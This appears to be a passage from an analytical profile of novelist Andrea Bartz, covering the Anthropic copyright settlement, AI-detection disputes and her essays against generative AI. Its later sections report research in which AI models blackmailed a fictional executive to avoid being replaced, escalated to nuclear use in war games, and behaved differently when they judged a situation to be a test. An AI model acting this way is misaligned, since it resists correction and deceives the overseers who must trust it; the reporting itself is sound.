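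The settlement made piracy look expensive. But under Alsup's ruling, an AI company can buy one copy of a novel and train on it, and the author earns only the royalty on that sale. For this reason, NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* suggested that the case might be more of a win for AI companies than for publishing. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told NPR, "Training AI on books is fair use under copyright law." That is too strong, because the decision came from one trial judge and Anthropic settled before an appeals court could review it.

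Graeber was less enthusiastic about the settlement than Bartz. He told NPR he was proud that a "ragtag bunch of authors" had held together and got a meaningful sum out of Anthropic. But he said he was "much poorer for this settlement", having spent more than two years travelling and discussing strategy and turned down a lot of work.

Bartz also thought the money was too little, because about $3,000, shared with a publisher, would change nobody's life and Anthropic could easily afford more. Both points are true, but the sum is hard to call unfair as damages for piracy, since it is four times the usual $750 and hundreds of times the price of an e-book. It looks small mainly as payment for training, which the authors had no claim to after Alsup's ruling.

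She disagreed mainly with the ruling itself. She wrote that she does not write novels to help an algorithm "mimic my voice and spit out commodity knockoffs" that compete with the originals, or to make its owners enormously rich. She also told NPR that the algorithm's makers are using it "to essentially try to put us out of a job". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Andrea Bartz declares victory, issues warning to AI companies in NYT* quoted her alongside the head of the Association of American Publishers, who also rejected Alsup's view of fair use.

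The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib accept much of what Bartz fears but think she is wrong about copyright. *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts from the US Constitution, under which copyright exists to encourage new work. Books are expensive to write and cheap to copy, so without protection few people could afford to write one. Goldstein and Salib argue that paying authors for AI training would not lead to more new work. While AI writes badly, readers will keep buying human books, and authors need no protection from it. Once it writes well and cheaply, the public will have plenty to read and no reason to protect human authors from competition. They think the government should help people who lose their living, preferably through a universal basic income, because copyright would help novelists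 but not the customer service workers whom chatbots are also replacing.

They also answer the complaint that AI companies grew rich on other people's work by pointing out that copyright has always allowed this to some extent. David Bowie and Nirvana drew on the Velvet Underground's style and owed the band nothing, because copyright protects songs but not style. This is a good reply to Bartz's complaint about her voice, which another novelist could imitate without her permission, but a weaker reply to her objection to the copying, because Anthropic copied whole books.

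The argument about incentives is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out AI-written books that are worse than a human author's but cheap enough to take some of her sales. A novelist can lose her next contract even if she keeps most of her readers. Bartz was already wondering in 2025 whether her publisher would keep her, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. If enough authors in that position gave up, there would be fewer good new books, which is what Goldstein and Salib say copyright should prevent. They do accept that training might need to be paid for if AI could copy any style but never invent one. They suggest that the law could then protect only truly original work, or that AI companies could hire the innovators, but neither would do much for a writer of dependable thrillers.

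Bartz lacks evidence that this is happening to authors like her. A lack of such evidence also decided a similar case against Meta in 2025. NPR reported that the judge ruled for Meta because the authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had not shown that the company's use of their books affected the market for those books. Authors who could show such an effect would have a better chance on fair use than Bartz had before Judge Alsup.

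## Her public case against generative AI, 2025 and 2026

When the Anthropic settlement became public, Bartz complained that AI companies had taken authors' property. She said so in Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025), a press release from a law firm on the authors' side. By March 2026 she was writing that AI-written books would damage readers' trust, and in April she argued that people should avoid all generative AI as far as they can.

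### *Shy Girl* and the fear of false accusations

Mia Ballard first self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl*. Hachette released it in Britain in autumn 2025 and planned an American edition for the following April. Readers had been complaining about the prose for months, but Hachette withdrew the book only after *The New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). The detection company Pangram scored the text as 78 per cent AI, according to Fortune (2026). Ballard denied using AI and blamed a freelance editor.

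Bartz responded in the *Times* on 25 March with an essay that Currier (2026) excerpted. She expected readers to start asking her, "Did you actually write this?" Readers can still recognise the rhythms and word choices typical of popular chatbots, she argued, but they will lose that ability as the models improve, and then they will suspect everyone. Publishers' contracts require original work, but publishers have only unreliable detection software "and vibes" to enforce them. She discussed the essay on WNYC radio the next day, in *Writing Novels in the Age of A.I.*

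Five days later, in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, Bartz turned to writers falsely accused of using AI. She imagined spiteful writers ruining their rivals and politicians getting unflattering books cancelled before publication. A stranger had recently called one of her own writing tips "infomercial slop", and she did not know how she could prove that she wrote it. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) makes the similar point that the scandal will probably taint Ballard's name, whatever the truth is. Bartz was not always careful about this herself. In an email she reproduced in the post, she referred to "SHY GIRL's AI usage" as though it were established, but on 4 April she added that she had no idea what had really happened.

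Bartz's opinion of AI detectors changed twice in two months. Readers had told her that some free detectors label everything as AI-generated to sell a service that "humanizes" the text. Then the founder of Verify My Writing, which certifies human work using Pangram's technology, wrote to her to say that his product was better. Bartz gave it a sample of her own prose and a ChatGPT imitation, and it identified both correctly. But a *Wall Street Journal* writer found that Pangram gave inconsistent verdicts on the same newspaper articles. In May the critic Ron Charles had ChatGPT write an item in his voice, paid Verify My Writing $10 and got a certificate saying it was fully human. Bartz went back to thinking that only a confession or a prompt left in the text can settle whether a writer used AI.

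Charles found the detector missing AI text, which is a different error from flagging human writing as AI. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt* gives Pangram's own estimate that the second error occurs about once in 10,000 texts. If that is right, the false accusations Bartz fears will come mostly from cheaper detectors and readers' hunches, but the *Journal*'s results are a reason to be wary of the estimate.

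She also looked at ways of proving authorship without a detector. Her essay had said that Ballard could have "slapped" the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" stamp on her cover. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Guild, replied that authors must first sign a licence that makes them liable for fraud if they lie. Bartz regretted writing "slapped" but still thought some authors would risk lying. She writes her novels in Google Docs, which saves every revision, and for now she thinks such records are the best evidence available, though they are not much help with a two-line writing tip.

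### Twenty-one reasons

*Why I'm against the use of generative AI altogether*, which Bartz posted in her newsletter on 10 April 2026, lists 21 reasons in four groups. The piracy of books, which had been central to her lawsuit, is number twelve. The newsletter's archive page shows about 840 likes for the post, compared with 90 for her October 2025 post on why she sued.

The first group of arguments is about harm to users. Bartz says that chatbots weaken critical thinking, replace human company and lead some people to lose touch with reality. She cites an OpenAI estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania or psychosis, though the estimate does not distinguish those who were already ill. She also considers it plagiarism to put your name on text that a chatbot wrote.

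Seven reasons concern the companies' conduct, mostly OpenAI's. She objects to OpenAI's agreement to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", to its president's $25 million donation to Donald Trump's super PAC, and to a child-safety coalition that it set up without telling the members who was behind it. Two reasons concern Anthropic. She faults it for supplying Claude to the surveillance company Palantir and for starting an arms race when its founders left OpenAI to build a more ethical competitor. The emphasis on OpenAI may come from her sources, since she thanks the campaign QuitGPT for many of her data points.

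As examples of exploitation, she cites the pirated books, Kenyan workers who label horrific material for a few dollars a day, laid-off Americans who train the systems replacing them, and the water and electricity that data centres use. She also says an "author" can now "write" more than 200 books a year. The Liverpool article mentions a likely example, the romance writer Coral Hart, who boasted of producing 200 books with AI under 21 pen names.

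The last six reasons are about losing control of AI. Bartz begins with superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability at nearly every intellectual task. OpenAI had just said it was coming. She then discusses chatbots that encouraged suicide and models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### From bad companies to not using AI

Bartz writes that generative AI, "in a vacuum", has functions that help people and even the planet. But she argues that using it enriches companies that put profit above human welfare, and that no time saved is worth that. She concludes in her subtitle that the technology "cannot be used ethically".

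That goes further than the argument supports. Someone who downloads a free model and runs it on her own computer pays AI companies nothing. Using the free version of ChatGPT may cost OpenAI money, though it also adds to the user numbers that attract investors. To rule out these uses, Bartz needs her other reasons, such as plagiarism or the pirated books.

She also does business with other companies she disapproves of. A week later she admitted that she was still on Meta's platforms and on Substack, and she writes in Google Docs even though Google makes the chatbot Gemini. Her case against using AI products therefore depends on AI companies being much worse than the others, since helping a bad company isn't enough to rule out a product. The main reason she gives is that AI companies have admitted their technology could cause mass unemployment or kill everyone. If that danger is real and customers'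 money adds to it, getting a holiday itinerary doesn't justify subscribing. One subscription makes almost no difference, as in any boycott, but she was trying to recruit more people.

Her case therefore depends heavily on the last group of reasons, and three of those are easy to check.

### The war games, the blackmail and the one-in-four chance

Bartz writes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "opted to use nuclear weapons" in 95 per cent of simulated war games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. In that paper, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, without using a weapon. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also uses the figure for threats.

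Actual use was common too. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* counted 20 games out of 21 in which at least one side did so, also 95 per cent, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put the share at about 75 per cent. The two articles may just have counted different things. If the two sides of each game are counted separately, Payne's percentages give 32 cases out of 42, or 76 per cent, and those 32 could easily be spread over 20 games.

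Bartz's wording is close to the Common Dreams headline *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026). The wording is defensible if it means at least one player used a nuclear weapon in nearly every game, but not as a measure of how often each model chose to. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

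Payne had also designed these crises to test escalation. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that strategists already take advice from such systems. Another of his findings would have supported Bartz's case better: the models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none of them ever conceded, even when losing.

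The blackmail claim is more misleading. Bartz says that a chatbot "got wind" that it would be switched off and blackmailed the engineers responsible, but this happened in a constructed test. According to Anthropic's original account, quoted in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, the company gave Claude Opus 4 emails implying that a fictional engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair.

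Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports a larger version with 16 models from several companies. The researchers told each model to serve American interests, then let it discover that an executive who was having a secret affair planned to replace it with a model that had different goals. They closed off the alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96 per cent of the time. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

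Bartz is right that the models acted "independently", in the sense that nobody told them to blackmail anyone. The result is worrying even though it came from a test. In another experiment, Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. But her readers would think that a chatbot had threatened real people, and she could have explained in half a sentence that the people were fictional.

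Her third claim, that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of catastrophic consequences at one in four, holds up. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Dario Amodei said at a conference that September that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance of them going "really, really well". The interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's phrase could also cover lesser disasters. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites similar estimates from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk, who has gone as high as 20. These are personal judgements, but they support her statement that people who build AI think it could kill us.

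She is selective about when to believe such people. She accepts Sam Altman's forecast that AI will outperform humans at nearly everything by 2030, but doesn't believe that he wants guardrails. She also dismisses "embrace it or fall behind" as marketing from a sector that many economists consider a bubble. Her selectiveness makes some sense, since a warning about your own product is usually more credible than a promise to behave, although predicting that the product will surpass everyone is also good advertising.

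### Writers who use it

Some writers defend the tools on artistic grounds. In *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, published in The Yale Review, the novelist Christopher Sorrentino describes pushing ChatGPT into deranged stories and laughing aloud at its clichés and mixed metaphors. He found that these systems could add style and voice to prose, though people fear they remove both. His essay is a good answer to Bartz's charge of plagiarism, at least where the writer is open about using AI. She defines plagiarism as passing off someone else's work as your own, and Sorrentino has published an account of how he used ChatGPT. The essay does not answer her objection to the companies, and he admits that his pleasure was sometimes guilty.

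The Fortune essay, by a painter who used AI to write a memoir, accuses publishers of hypocrisy. HarperCollins produces audiobooks with synthetic voices and has licensed some of its nonfiction for AI training. Simon & Schuster's Dutch group is trying out AI translation. Bloomsbury put an AI-generated stock image on the cover of a Sarah J. Maas novel, and says it did not know the image was AI-generated. So an author who gives up chatbots may still be sharing her earnings with a company that uses AI.

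The memoirist also says a machine taught them what an em dash was. Bartz has an agent, an editor at a large publisher and novelist friends who read her drafts. A first-time writer with none of these gives up more than Bartz does by refusing to use a chatbot.

### "Steeped in privilege"

Bartz acknowledged some of this on 17 April in *Exactly how to resist generative AI*, where she called her position more extreme than most people's and "steeped in privilege". She had begun the first essay as satire but decided that mocking people for using AI did not help. She now said that every AI company was bad but that not every use of AI was, which is hard to reconcile with the subtitle from a week earlier.

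She asked readers to cut down on generative AI rather than give it up entirely, and compared this to eating a plant-based diet except for cheese. She suggested they keep the "mission-critical" uses and find people to help with the rest. A friend was helping with her website in return for publishing advice, and another author had traded sewing lessons for help in pitching to podcasts. These ideas suit people with skilled friends and free time, and Bartz admits that they will not always be practical.

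In both April essays, Bartz asks opponents of AI not to harass people who use it. She argues in the second that bullying is wrong and that it also drives writers to hide their AI use, which makes "human-made" labels worthless. She also thinks it is wrong to run another writer's words through an AI detector without permission. She says authors should state publicly that they do not use AI, and she planned to ask her publisher to print such a statement on the copyright page of her next book. *The Last Ferry Out* already had a notice about AI.

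For years she had considered the global rise of fascism the greatest threat of the time, but she now put the pursuit of superintelligence first. She argued that if a company or an AI became more powerful than the government, lawmakers would no longer be able to regulate it. So she told readers to press for regulation now and to support candidates who favour it, particularly Alex Bores in New York. She did not say what the laws should require. On 6 May she held a recorded discussion with Saul Austerlitz, who has written a book on activism, and Aurelio Aguirre about making AI companies accountable.

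### A treaty

After the settlement received final approval in July 2026, Bartz told NPR that the only thing that made sense to her was a "non-proliferation agreement", a treaty that could be extended internationally. She did not say who would sign it, what it would forbid or how anyone would check compliance. NPR quoted her after a lawyer had explained how hard it would be to enforce American authors' rights against Chinese AI companies, but it is unclear whether she had copyright or superintelligence in mind, and the two would need very different treaties.

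The nuclear comparison also has a drawback for Bartz, because an AI treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 might stop new competitors while leaving OpenAI and Anthropic in place. The 1968 treaty prohibits most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but let the five that already had them keep them, on a promise to negotiate disarmament that they have not fulfilled. Bartz thinks every AI company is bad, so she would presumably want limits on what the existing ones can build. Governments would then have to agree on something they can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, and let inspectors into data centres.

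### *Delete Your Account*

Her sixth novel is due out on 11 May 2027. *Marie Claire* revealed the cover on 7 December 2026, along with a letter from Bartz to readers, her most recent statement on AI. In *I Sued Anthropic for $1.5 Billion*, Bartz (2026) says she had the idea in 2024, when she "could sense some darkness bubbling beneath the novelty" of chatbots. She says she has never had so much fun writing.

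The heroine, Sarah Remlinger, is a failing writer who envies Monica Moore, the author of a hit thriller that kills its protagonist halfway through. According to Penguin Random House's *Delete Your Account*, Sarah gets early access to a chatbot called WrAIterly and one night asks it for a manuscript like Moore's, telling herself that she will not use it. The power goes out, and she wakes tied up in the boot of a moving car, as in the first scene of Moore's book. She has twenty-four hours to rewrite the story before she reaches the protagonist's death.

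Several of Bartz's arguments appear in that plot. Sarah asks for an imitation of another novelist, which is what Bartz accuses AI companies of selling. Sarah's excuse resembles one that Bartz predicted in her March email to Rasenberger, that a writer was only using AI "to get the juices flowing". Sarah also wonders whether she has AI psychosis, which is on the April list. The publisher calls the novel satirical, so Bartz has returned to the approach she dropped in April, though the description suggests that the novel targets tech companies as well as the people who use their products. No reviews have appeared yet, which is normal five months before publication.
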